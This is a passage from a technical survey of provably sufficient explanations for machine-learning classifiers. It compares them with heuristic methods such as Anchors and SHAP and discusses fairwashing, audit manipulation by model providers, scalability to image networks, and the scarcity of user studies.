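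The solver took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average to check an explanation, depending on the dataset. When an explanation failed, the program could also repair it with the deletion procedure, trying to free the features the heuristic had left out before those it had listed. Repair took about 8 seconds on average for the German credit data and less than half a second for the others. For models of this size, a provider who already uses heuristic explanations could therefore add an exact check with little extra computing time. An outsider could not run the check without access to the model's internals, which the solver needs.

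### How far Anchors falls short of its own promise

A rule fails the solver's test if even one of millions of possible inputs is a counterexample. Anchors offers a weaker guarantee. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the method, describes it as a guarantee that the rule's precision reaches a chosen threshold with at least a chosen probability. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that get the same decision. A rule that holds for 96 percent of the matching inputs therefore meets a 95 percent threshold but still counts as insufficient in the table above.

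To find out whether Anchors keeps its own promise, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, computed the precision by counting instead of sampling:

precision = (permitted inputs that match the rule and get the same decision) / (permitted inputs that match the rule).

They did this for small neural networks whose weights and intermediate values are all −1 or 1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. They explained 300 decisions from each of three datasets, with the threshold set at 95 percent. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The counted precision differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult, mostly because Anchors overestimated it. A typical rule for the adult data thus held for roughly two thirds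 of the inputs it matched.

Anchors is supposed to describe the model near the person concerned, so Narodytska and colleagues repeated the count using only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features. The gap for adult fell to 0.20, but the other two changed little, to 0.08 for lending and 0.21 for recidivism. The counting program guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. That guarantee alone is too loose to support these figures, but the program's actual error in earlier measurements was about 4 percent.

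A more serious objection is that some of the measured gap comes from differences in how the inputs are weighted. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) describes methods like Anchors as sampling from the training data or from a distribution inferred from them, whereas a count gives every combination of values the same weight. In the lending example, {B} (no recent default) leads to approval in 75 percent of cases if all profiles are equally common. If only one in twenty people with a clean record has neither a high income nor group membership, {B} leads to approval in 95 percent of cases and qualifies as an anchor. Both figures are correct given their assumptions about how common each profile is.

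Marques-Silva accepts part of this objection. He repeats the 2019 error rates for Anchors but concedes that they were calculated as if every input were possible. He also cites later work that found less negative results, on average, when known facts were used to rule out some inputs. He still considers heuristic methods unlikely to justify trust.

An auditor looking for discrimination can't rely much on a rule that is right about most people, because the exceptions may all belong to the same group. In the lending example, {B} fails for one person in twenty, always someone outside the protected group whom the model refuses. Such an explanation looks accurate when averaged over the population, and the fewer people the model harms, the more accurate it looks.

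### Rules that contradict each other

If explanations are only mostly right, two of them can conflict. Suppose all eight profiles in the lending example are equally common and Anchors uses a threshold of 70 percent. Anchors then accepts "no recent default" as an explanation for an approval and "no high income" as an explanation for a refusal, since each rule is right in three cases out of four. An applicant with no recent default and no high income matches both rules, which predict opposite outcomes.

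This cannot happen with two sufficient explanations of the same model. If one guarantees approval and the other refusal, no permitted input can match both, because the model would have to both approve and refuse it.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for such conflicts by repeating the original Anchors experiments. For three datasets and four types of model, they computed the rules for the people in the validation data, then used a solver to find pairs of rules with different predictions that could apply to the same input. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the conflicting pairs as a percentage of all pairs with different predictions.

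| Model | adult | recidivism | lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 4.03% | 0.31% | 2.47% |
| Random forest | 3.27% | 0.25% | 1.18% |
| Logistic regression | 7.86% | 7.81% | 9.38% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

The percentages are small, but there are so many pairs of rules that the neural network for the adult data, with 597 rules, had 3,212 conflicts. Some of these conflicts may never affect anyone, because Siala and colleagues excluded inputs that contradict themselves, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not people who are very unlikely to exist. They suggest that more accurate models have fewer conflicts. The lending data do not fit this well, since logistic regression was nearly the most accurate of the four models but had the highest share of conflicts.

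Marques-Silva co-wrote all the studies that reported these error rates and is one of the main developers of the formal alternative. This calls for caution about the choice of test, which inherently favours formal methods. It matters less for the results, because anyone with the model can run a counterexample through it and see whether the decision changes.

### Explanations read off a simple model

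A provider might avoid heuristics by using a model that people can read, such as a decision tree or an ordered list of rules. Marques-Silva shows that even then the obvious explanation can be wrong or too long. In one of his trees, with five yes/no features, a decision follows a path that tests all five, although the values of two are enough to guarantee that decision whatever the other three are. If one of those three were a protected feature, an auditor who saw it on the path might mistake it for evidence of bias.

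The rules in his list apply in order, and the one that decides this case requires features 2, 4 and 6. These three features do not guarantee the decision, because an earlier rule about features 1 and 3 would change it if that rule applied. A sufficient explanation of this case is {3, 4, 6}. The deciding rule omits feature 3, which this explanation needs, and includes feature 2, which it does not.

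### The dispute over SHAP

SHAP gives every feature a score instead of selecting a set, so a solver cannot check its output simply by looking for a counterexample. Marques-Silva instead compares exact SHAP scores with the features that occur in subset-minimal explanations. He argues that a feature that occurs in none of these explanations should score zero, and he constructs small models in which such a feature has a nonzero score.

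One of these models has four yes/no features. It returns 1 if feature 4 is present and exactly two of the other three are present, and 0 otherwise. For an input with all four features, the model returns 0, and it would still return 0 without feature 4, so the only subset-minimal explanation is {1, 2, 3}.

Fixing feature 4 at 1 shifts the model's average output as follows:

- With none of the others fixed, the average rises from 3/16 to 3/8, a change of 3/16.
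- With one or two of the others fixed, it rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a change of 1/4.
- With all three fixed, it stays at 0.

SHAP gives equal weight to the four cases of none, one, two or three fixed features, so the score is (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 11/64, or about 0.17. The other three features score about −0.12 each. The feature that cannot affect this decision has the largest score in absolute value. Marques-Silva concludes that such scores mislead people about which features matter, and that nobody should use them where trust is important.

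A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores measure how far a feature's value moves the average output, and that feature 4 does move it. Someone who knows nothing else about the input should think an output of 1 twice as likely after learning that feature 4 is present. On this view, the score is correct and misleads only readers who take it as a measure of sufficiency. That seems right, but a person who receives a list of scores for her own refused loan will probably read them as the reasons for the refusal.

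Suppose feature 4 is the protected one and an auditor is examining the whole model rather than this one decision. The sufficient explanation correctly implies that this decision does not depend on feature 4, but it does not show that other decisions do. If feature 3 were absent, the model would output 1 with feature 4 and 0 without it. Feature 4's nonzero SHAP score shows that the model uses it, because a feature the model never uses always scores zero when the scores are exact and all inputs are equally likely.

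A score of zero, however, does not prove that the model ignores a feature. In another of Marques-Silva's models, feature 4 scores zero because it raises the average in some cases and lowers it by the same amount in others. But it belongs to a subset-minimal explanation, {2, 4}, which proves that the model depends on it. In practice, SHAP scores are also approximations, and some versions take correlations between features into account. If postcode is correlated with group membership, such a version can give membership a non-zero score even when the model uses only postcode. An auditor therefore cannot safely base a finding on whether such a score is zero.

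Marques-Silva's examples are truth tables with four features. They prove that the two kinds of explanation can disagree, but they don't show how often this happens in models people use.

### Fairwashing and the argument from opposed interests

The errors so far have been accidental, but explanations can also mislead deliberately, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) called fairwashing in their paper *Fairwashing*. They imagine a company that fears an audit, so it presents a simple, readable model as the explanation of its complicated one. The simple model closely imitates the real model's decisions but treats the groups more equally.

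They assess such a stand-in by its fidelity, which is the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the real model, and its unfairness, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. On real data about income and reoffending, they found stand-ins with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

The lending model shows why this is possible. If the eight profiles are equally common, the real model approves half of the protected group and a quarter of everyone else. A stand-in that approves anyone with a clean record and a high income approves a quarter of each group and does not use P. It disagrees with the real model on only one profile in eight, which gives it a fidelity of 87.5 percent. An auditor who accepted that fidelity would see no difference between the groups' approval rates, although the real model's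 rates differ by 25 percentage points.

A stand-in can also supply explanations for single decisions. Fidelity is then an even weaker requirement, because Aïvodji and colleagues define it as agreement about the one person concerned. For example, the real model and the stand-in both refuse the applicant outside the group who has a clean record but no high income. According to the stand-in, his lack of a high income is enough for refusal. In the real model it isn't, since a group member with the same record and income gets the loan.

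Bordt and colleagues turn this kind of possibility into a general argument about adversarial settings, where the provider of an explanation has a motive to mislead its recipient. The provider also has many explanations to choose from, because different methods, and even different settings of the same method, explain one decision differently. No agreed standard determines which explanation is correct, so the recipient cannot show that the provider picked a bad one. Better methods would not remove the conflict of interest.

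Provably sufficient explanations weaken this argument but don't defeat it. They have a standard of correctness, so an auditor with the right access can refute a false one. However, the provider still chooses which of a decision's correct explanations to disclose.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, goes further than Bordt and colleagues. It argues that explanations computed after the fact are structurally incapable of certifying that a model applies the same reasoning to all groups. The argument applies to methods that ignore the model's internals, and it relies on the point that observed data alone cannot settle causal questions. A verifier does use the internals, and it can determine whether any two permitted inputs that differ only in P get different decisions. It cannot determine whether group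 membership influences a person's income or postcode, so for such questions the survey's conclusion also applies to proofs.

Popoola and Sheppard also describe two loan applicants who differ only in group membership and both get the loan, but receive different explanations. Proofs do not prevent this. In the lending example, a provider can truthfully give the explanation {B, P} to an approved member of the group and {A, B} to a non-member with the same record and income.

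### Which manipulations a proof excludes

Each way of misleading an auditor exploits something she takes for granted.

| Manipulation | Assumption it exploits | Does a proof of sufficiency exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling gaps: the model behaves differently on an explainer's test inputs than on real people | The model treats artificial inputs as it treats real ones | Yes, if the permitted inputs include all real people |
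| Stand-in model: the provider explains an imitation of the model | A model that mostly agrees with the real one decides for the same reasons | Yes, if the verifier runs on the real model |
| Swapped model: the provider shows the auditor one model and uses another | The model under audit is the model in use | No |
| Convenient choice among true explanations | The explanation given is the whole reason, or a typical one | No |
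| Convenient choice of permitted changes | The guarantee covers the changes that matter to the auditor | No, though the auditor can object if she knows the permitted inputs |

The stand-in fails because a reason is proved sufficient for one particular model. When a verifier checks the stand-in's reason for the refusal against the real lending model, it finds the group member who gets the loan without a high income. But a dishonest provider could also run the verifier on the stand-in. The proof would then be valid, but for the wrong model, and the auditor would be in the same position as if the provider had swapped the model.

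Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study swapping in audits by query, where a platform gives the regulator different answers from those it gives its users. They point out that regulators usually have to announce an audit, which gives the platform time to prepare. They also cite two cases involving outside researchers who worked with Meta. In one, the data Meta supplied contained inconsistencies, and in the other, Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Neither case establishes that Meta intended to deceive, but both show that what researchers examine may differ from what users get.

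They propose that the auditor compare the platform's answers with cases whose correct outcome she already knows. She has to keep these cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can always present a model that seems both fair and honest, as long as she considers at least one fair model plausible. Such a platform could attach a valid proof of sufficiency to every answer, because the model it presents is a real model and the explanations are true of it. Linking the proof to the model in use requires another method, such as a cryptographic commitment.

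A proof does not exclude the two remaining manipulations, through the testing order and the radius, because they involve no false statement and the proof verifies only the claim the provider chose to make.

### Full coverage and people who do not exist

A sampling method tests the model only on the inputs it samples, so the model's behavior on other inputs does not affect the explanation. A verifier covers every permitted input, so a single counterexample among them rules out a proof, however rare that input is and whether or not someone designed the model to behave unusually there.

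The same thoroughness makes explanations longer when the permitted inputs include impossible people. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have no recent default, a high income and a job. For someone who has all three, the verifier lets employment vary and finds an applicant with a high income but no job. The model refuses this applicant, so the job stays in the explanation. Siala and colleagues illustrate background knowledge with almost the same case, in which someone without a job cannot have a salary above 50,000. Once we exclude such people, a high income implies a job, so the explanation needs only the income and the absence of a recent default.

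The provable explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for the German credit data had 9 of 21 features on average, compared with 2.2 for Anchors. The provable explanations had to hold for practically every combination of feature values, including combinations that no applicant could have. Some of the difference comes from those impossible combinations, and the rest from features that Anchors wrongly left out. Their figures do not separate the two.

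Excluding impossible applicants from the proof does not bring back the sampling gap. A model that discriminates against real applicants but treats artificial ones well is still exposed, because the real applicants remain among the permitted inputs. But if the provider's list of impossible combinations rules out a few real applicants, the proof no longer covers them, and the model can treat them in any way without making the explanation false. An auditor should therefore ask for that list along with the proof and check it against real applications.

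The table's conclusions about manipulation follow from the definitions, not from experiments. The studies that measured error rates involved no dishonest provider, because the researchers trained the models themselves and wanted accurate results. Aïvodji and colleagues and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues do assume a dishonest provider, but one who supplies a stand-in model or altered answers, not proofs of sufficiency. Under the definitions, a provider of formal explanations can still choose the testing order, the radius and the excluded combinations. Measuring how much discrimination a provider could hide from a competent auditor this way would take an experiment in which someone tries it on real models and real data.

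## How large the explanations are and which networks they reach

A proof of sufficiency helps an auditor only if someone can compute it for the model in use and the explanation leaves out enough features to be informative. Researchers have tested both conditions mostly on image classifiers, where each pixel is a feature.

### How much of an image an explanation contains

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method of the same name with VeriX+, an improved version of Wu and colleagues' VERIX. The comparison used two networks that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, 784 pixels per image) and two that recognise ten kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB, 1,024 pixels). One network in each pair is fully connected and the other is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. The table gives the average size of an explanation, its share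 of the image and the average computing time on an Apple M2 Pro processor. The last column shows FAME's results after an exact verifier has tried to remove more pixels.

| Network | Radius | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME with exact refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 pixels (36%), 14 s | 225 pixels (29%), 9 s | 224 pixels (29%), 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 pixels (20%), 57 s | 122 pixels (16%), 6 s | 114 pixels (14%), 34 s |
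| Signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 pixels (31%), 56 s | 333 pixels (32%), 5 s | 333 pixels (32%), 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 pixels (33%), 185 s | 322 pixels (31%), 7 s | 322 pixels (31%), 138 s |

The shares for traffic signs are based on the usual assumption that a feature is a whole pixel, not one of its three colour values. The averages exclude images that need no explanation because no permitted change alters their classification. FAME was faster on all four networks, but its explanations were smaller on only three, so its size advantage is less consistent than the paper claims.

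The smallest explanations in the table have 114 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 allows a change of up to 12 of the 255 steps between black and white. The network is therefore guaranteed to output the same digit if those 114 pixels keep their exact values and each of the other 670 becomes at most 12 steps lighter or darker. The guarantee does not cover a smudge, a thicker stroke or a missing piece of the digit. For traffic signs, the radius of 0.01 allows a change of only two steps. The 700 or so pixels that a sign's explanation leaves out may still strongly affect the network's output, because the proof covers only changes that most people would not notice.

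The size of an explanation depends heavily on the radius. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues explained a digit classifier at several radii, and the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. The smaller radius corresponds to one brightness step and the larger to three. A provider can therefore make explanations look much more concise by choosing a smaller radius without saying so.

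Their result for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes, is an extreme case. The network was so sensitive to small changes that they chose a radius of 0.001, and the explanations still had 308 of 1,024 pixels on average. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels per colour. The proof is mathematically valid, but the original is the only image it covers that such a file can store.

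### How incomplete verifiers save time

The deletion procedure is slow because it runs the verifier once for each feature, and each run can take exponential time in the worst case. It cannot test every feature separately and then free all those that pass, because changing them together can change the decision. In the lending example, the applicant with a high income, a clean record and group membership keeps her approval if only A or only P changes, but not if both do.

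VeriX+ saves some time by testing groups of pixels together and splitting a group only if the test fails. FAME instead uses an incomplete verifier that returns numbers as well as a yes or no. For each competing class, the verifier calculates a margin, which is the current class's guaranteed lead before any pixel changes. It also calculates the most that permitted changes to each pixel could reduce that margin. FAME can free a set of pixels at once if their maximum reductions add up to no more than the margin for every competing class.

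Boumazouza and colleagues give a small example with three features and two competing classes.

| | Cost against class 1 (margin 10) | Cost against class 2 (margin 20) | Largest share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| Feature 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with the feature that uses the smallest share of any margin. It frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which together use 5 of the 10 points against class 1 and 11 of the 20 against class 2. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the total against class 1 to 12, above the limit of 10, so feature 2 stays in the explanation.

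The calculated effect of freeing each pixel is less accurate when many pixels may vary at once. FAME therefore calculates these effects assuming that only a limited number of pixels change, frees no more than that number, then recalculates and continues. On the convolutional digit network, repeating the process reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122 and increased the computing time from 0.5 to 5.6 seconds.

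Each value is an upper limit, so it is always safe to free a feature on this basis. Keeping a feature doesn't prove that the explanation needs it. Feature 2, for example, may be there only because FAME added up worst cases that no single input produces together. As with any incomplete verifier, an auditor who sees a protected feature in the explanation still needs a counterexample to show that the decision can depend on it.

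### How far the fast explanations are from minimal

Boumazouza and colleagues checked how many unnecessary pixels FAME keeps. They first searched for counterexamples to identify pixels that must stay, then ran VeriX+ with its exact verifier on the undecided pixels. The average explanation shrank by 0.7 pixels for the fully connected digit network and by 8.6 for the convolutional one. It shrank by less than 0.1 pixels for the fully connected sign network and did not shrink for the other sign network.

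The paper's text reports an average "distance to minimality" of 44 pixels for the first digit network and 104 for the second. The paper defines this distance as the number of unnecessary pixels in FAME's explanation, but by that definition its table would give 0.7 and 8.6. The larger figures match a column labelled "candidate-set", which seems to count the pixels still undecided after the search for counterexamples. If so, FAME's explanations are much closer to minimal than the text suggests, provided that the exact verifier settled every question within its time limit.

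The larger figures still matter to an auditor. On the same reading, the search found counterexamples for only about 18 of the 122 pixels in an average explanation for the convolutional digit network. Most of the other 104 turned out to be necessary, but nobody could know this until the exact verifier ran. The exact step raised the average time from 6 seconds to 34 for that network and from 7 seconds to 138 for the convolutional sign network.

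An explanation can also be minimal without being small. For the convolutional sign network, VeriX+ on its own produced explanations of 338 pixels, while FAME's had 322 and were not proven minimal. The two methods free pixels in different orders, so they arrive at different sets.

Small differences between these averages mean little. For the fully connected sign network, the table lists an average explanation size of 243 pixels after one round of FAME and 333 after several, even though further rounds can only remove pixels from an explanation. The two averages probably cover different images.

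### How large a network can be

Another way to reach larger models is to verify a smaller network in place of the original. Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike, producing a reduced network whose outputs are ranges that always contain the original network's output. Any explanation that is sufficient for the reduced network is therefore also sufficient for the original. The simple models used for fairwashing, by contrast, only have to agree with the original most of the time. If verifying the reduced network doesn't determine whether a feature can be freed, the program enlarges the network and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the units and can return to the full network, so the explanations remain minimal.

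Compared with the ordinary deletion procedure, this cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 photographs and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Anchors needed about a second or less per image, but only 3 to 25 percent of its explanations were sufficient within the same radius. The CIFAR-10 network has more than four million weights, which is large for this field, but its explanations are guaranteed only within a radius of 0.001.

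Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a compact residual network, a deep network in which some connections skip layers. The network was built for verification competitions, had five convolutional layers, and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The radius was two brightness steps. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME took an average of 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper reports that repeated rounds freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, but that the full procedure freed only 241. The full procedure only adds a step that may free more pixels, so the two averages can't describe the same images. Depending on which figure is right, the explanations contain an average of 53 or 76 percent of the photograph.

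*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses the largest networks so far. Its seven-layer network has 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 non-linear units, and its three-layer network has about 218,000 parameters. Because verifiers often run out of time, the method sorts the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved safe to free, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. The first group is freed, and the other two together form the explanation. The verifier had 60 seconds per question.

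| Network and data | Radius | Size of explanation | With counterexample | Undecided | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 0.25 | 255 (32%) | 160 | 94 | 10 min | 10 |
| 3 layers, photographs | 8/255 | 462 (45%) | 210 | 252 | 19 min | 10 |
| 7 layers, digits | 0.25 | 457 (58%) | 207 | 249 | 74 min | 3 |
| 7 layers, photographs | 16/255 | 733 (72%) | 467 | 266 | 109 min | 3 |

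These guarantees are much stronger than FAME's, because a radius of 0.25 allows a change of 63 brightness steps. This is probably one reason the explanations are so large. With the ordinary definition and the same verifier, explaining the seven-layer network's decisions took about four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph. Those explanations were about the same size, but the verifier had not found a counterexample for any pixel in them, so they would not have shown an auditor that the network depends on any particular pixel.

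The new method finds counterexamples more easily because it lets undecided features vary while it tests the next one, but these counterexamples prove less. Normally, restoring the tested feature's original value is certain to restore the original decision, because the verifier has proved that the other changes are harmless. If some of those changes involve undecided features, the decision may stay different, and the tested feature may not have contributed to the change.

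De Palma and colleagues illustrate the method with a tumour classifier that has nine features. While the undecided feature 7 is held fixed, the verifier can prove that feature 8 is safe to free. When feature 7 may also vary, the verifier finds a counterexample, and feature 8 enters the explanation. An auditor can check this kind of result by running the model on the counterexample, then again with the tested feature restored to its original value. If the two decisions differ, the model depends on that feature.

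The common claim that only small networks can have provable explanations needs revising. De Palma and colleagues still describe explanations under the ordinary definition as difficult to scale beyond networks with tens of non-linear units, but researchers have now proved explanations sufficient for a network with 230,000. They have not proved those explanations minimal, because more than a third of the features in each one remained undecided. The evidence also comes from only six images, and researchers had trained the network specifically to be robust and easy to verify. An ordinary network of the same size would probably give worse results.

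De Palma and colleagues call these networks small compared with those used in many real applications. Their method handles feedforward networks built from rectified linear units, and extending it to other designs depends on progress in verification. None of the experiments described here explains a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. At 74 minutes each, 1,000 explanations would take one graphics processor 51 days. An auditor could spread the work over many machines, but a busy service could not routinely explain every decision this way.

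### Text and tabular data

Formal explanations of text are older than most of this work on images. De Palma and colleagues credit 2021 research on language models by La Malfa and colleagues with first limiting the guarantee to nearby inputs. But "nearby" is hard to define for text, because there is nothing halfway between two words.

Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem by working with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence. They tested a small medical-question classifier from a verification competition. Its explanations had 6.7 features on average and took less than a second to compute. The permitted changes apply to the numbers in the embedding, so the features seem to be those numbers and not words, and the explanation does not show an auditor which words led to the classification. The guarantee also covers points near the sentence's embedding that may not correspond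 to any sentence.

Auditors of lenders or employers usually examine decisions based on tabular data with perhaps a few dozen features, where explanation size and computing time are much smaller obstacles. The solver-based methods described earlier needed only seconds for boosted trees, and their explanations for the German credit data included 9 of 21 features on average. FAME can in principle also handle yes/no and categorical features, but its published experiments all use images.

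Explanations can be shorter still if the model has a suitable structure. An additive network processes each feature in a separate small network and adds up the results. The numerical version of the lending model has this form, since it approves an applicant when 2B + A + P is at least 2.5. An applicant with all three features scores 4, which is 1.5 more than she needs. Losing B would lower her score by 2, and losing A or P would lower it by 1 each. To find a smallest explanation, we free the features that lower the score least first, as long as the total reduction stays within 1.5. We can free A or P but not both, which leaves {B, P} or {A, B}.

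FAME uses the same kind of sum for ordinary networks, but there it may add up worst cases that cannot occur together. This problem does not arise in additive networks, because no feature influences the effect of another.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an efficient method. The method uses a verifier to rank the features by their worst-case effect on the output, then a binary search to find how many of the features with the smallest effects can be left free. The resulting explanation has the smallest possible number of features, which no practical method can guarantee for ordinary networks. The table compares this method with the deletion procedure in two testing orders.

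| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, least influential features first | Deletion, features in listed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 12.4 features, 474 s |
| Home-equity loans (FICO HELOC) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s | 16.6 features, 635 s |

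Four to six features would fit in a letter to an applicant, although she might not understand them. The method was not always faster, since it was the slowest on the home-equity data. On the credit data, the deletion procedure came very close to the smallest explanation size when it tested features in a good order.

Additive networks are also considered easy to interpret, because anyone can plot the effect of each feature. Bassan and colleagues show that plots based on samples can mislead. They replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test points, which cut the time to about 5 seconds for the credit data and 7 for the home-equity data. The verifier then confirmed only 31 percent and 25 percent of the resulting explanations, respectively. The samples missed narrow dips in the curves that could change the decision.

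An additive network cannot represent interactions between features. For example, it could not approve applicants exactly when two yes/no features have the same value. A provider with a more complicated model would have to replace it with an additive one, which might be less accurate. The replacement would also let an auditor with full access examine the small network for P on its own. If that network gives the same output for both values of P, none of the model's decisions depend on P, and the auditor can establish this without explaining any individual decision.

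### What shorter explanations give up

A better testing order shortens explanations without weakening the guarantee. For one digit classifier, Bassan and colleagues' explanations averaged 153 pixels when they tested the least influential pixels first and 231 when they went through the image in order. De Palma and colleagues found a larger effect on traffic signs, where the original VERIX order gave 737 pixels and a newer order gave 352.

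Starting with the least influential features can make the explanation less revealing, because a protected feature will be freed early if it has little effect on the case at hand. An auditor looking for signs of discrimination would want that feature tested last. The shortest explanation and the most revealing one may therefore come from different orders, and a provider has a respectable reason to choose the order that gives the shortest.

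Training may affect the size of explanations as much as the explanation method does. The fully connected digit network in the FAME experiments and the smallest digit network that De Palma and colleagues trained both have two hidden layers of ten units. Explanations for the FAME network needed 224 pixels at a radius of 0.05. Explanations for the other network needed only 71 pixels at a radius of 0.1, which is a stronger guarantee, and took 21 seconds per image. De Palma and colleagues had trained their network with a penalty on large weights, which encourages a network to rely on fewer inputs. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected their images differently, but it suggests that providers could get much shorter explanations if they planned for them during training, though this doesn't help with models already in use.

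In 2025, Bassan, Eliav and Gur published a way to train a network to output a concise sufficient reason along with each prediction. The reason is itself a learned output, so it can be wrong, and a verifier still has to check it. Checking a finished explanation takes one query, which requires far less computation than one query per feature. But a provider who controls the training could also teach the network to leave a protected feature out of its reasons whenever a valid alternative exists.

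Another option is to require that the decision stay the same for most permitted inputs, say 95 percent, instead of all. This differs from Anchors if a program proves the percentage rather than estimating it from samples. Even a proven percentage has the weakness seen in the lending example, where {B} can pass although its only exceptions are the people the model discriminates against.

If a protected feature P remains in such an explanation because dropping it would push the percentage below the threshold, P must still change the decision for someone, provided that the calculation assumes the same distribution of the other features for both values of P. The absence of P, however, is even less reassuring under the weaker guarantee.

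Using coarser features also shortens the list. Most studies of colour images already count a pixel as one feature, although it has three colour values. A program could instead treat a patch of 16 pixels as one feature. The guarantee would remain complete, but the whole patch would have to stay in the explanation if a change to any part of it could alter the decision. The explanation would name fewer items but might cover more of the image. Combining income, savings and debts into "financial situation" would have the same effect in tabular data, and a provider could use such a grouping to hide a doubtful feature among respectable ones.

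An explanation could also state ranges instead of exact values, as work on "space explanations" does by describing regions of inputs. Ordinary sufficient explanations fix each listed feature at the applicant's own value. If they list her income as 43,210 euros, the proof applies only to people who earn exactly that amount, and there may be no others. For example, the numerical lending model gives an applicant with B = 1, A = 0.8 and P = 0 a score of 2.8. Fixing A and B at these values is sufficient for approval. Requiring B = 1 and A of at least 0.5 is also sufficient, whatever the value of P, and covers far more people.

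The second explanation names the same two features, so it is no shorter, but an auditor can compare it with the lender's written policy and with other applicants. It also gives the lender a choice of minimums. If B can take values between 0 and 1 as well, the lender can lower B's minimum to 0.9 by raising A's to 0.7. Neither region contains the other, and the definition of sufficiency provides no basis for choosing between them.

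## Experiments on whether people understand such explanations

An explanation helps an auditor only if she draws correct conclusions about the model from it. Only experiments with people can show whether she does, even when the explanation looks easy to use because it has just two or three features or gives a minimum income instead of an exact one. Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment in which participants received explanations that a verifier had proved sufficient for a model's decisions, though they may have missed one that uses different terms. For now, the evidence must come from studies of similar explanations.

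Researchers who develop provable explanations usually evaluate them without human readers. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), on linear models that may decline to decide, is typical. It measures computing time and the number of features, but does not test fidelity because the proofs guarantee it. The number of features thus serves as a proxy for how well people understand the result. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* mentions a general criticism that such reasons may become too large to comprehend when there are many variables, but nobody seems to have measured the size at which this happens.

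Other research on explainable AI also seldom includes tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, such as "human feedback" or "user interview". Of these, 128 had tested their method on people, or 0.7 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study" or "participants". They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had involved users. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold undercount would raise their figure only to 7 percent.

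Many of the tests were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants, and many asked little more than whether people considered the method explainable. Papers without tests often assumed that concise explanations are clear.

### Predicting a model's decisions from a rule

Researchers often test understanding by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Of the methods tested this way, Anchors is the most similar to provably sufficient explanations, but its rules are not guaranteed to hold, so someone who applies one correctly can still make a wrong prediction.

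Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchors in 2018 and tested it on 26 students with some knowledge of machine learning. The students predicted the model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort with Anchors rules than with linear explanations or no explanation. They could answer that they did not know, an option that suits rules because a rule makes clear which inputs it covers.

Hase and Bansal (2020) got a different result. According to *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), LIME helped their participants predict decisions on tabular data better than Anchors did. This is surprising if, as the same paper argues, if-then rules match the way people naturally reason. LIME may have done better partly because Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input. In the lending example, {A, B} covers only two of the eight possible applicants. Someone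 who must also predict the other six has to guess, whereas LIME's weights at least suggest which decision is more likely. An auditor who may leave a case open is more like the students in 2018.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports a similar test in which people predicted the output of programs that detect machine-written text. Neither Anchors nor SHAP improved their predictions significantly, and after seeing LIME explanations they did about 13 percent worse than before. Yet they rated LIME the most useful of the three methods and Anchors the least. An auditor's opinion of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helps her.

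Sufficient explanations have no exceptions, but they are often much longer than Anchors rules and so cover far fewer applicants. Nobody seems to have tested whether people learn more about a model from a long rule that always holds or a short one that usually does.

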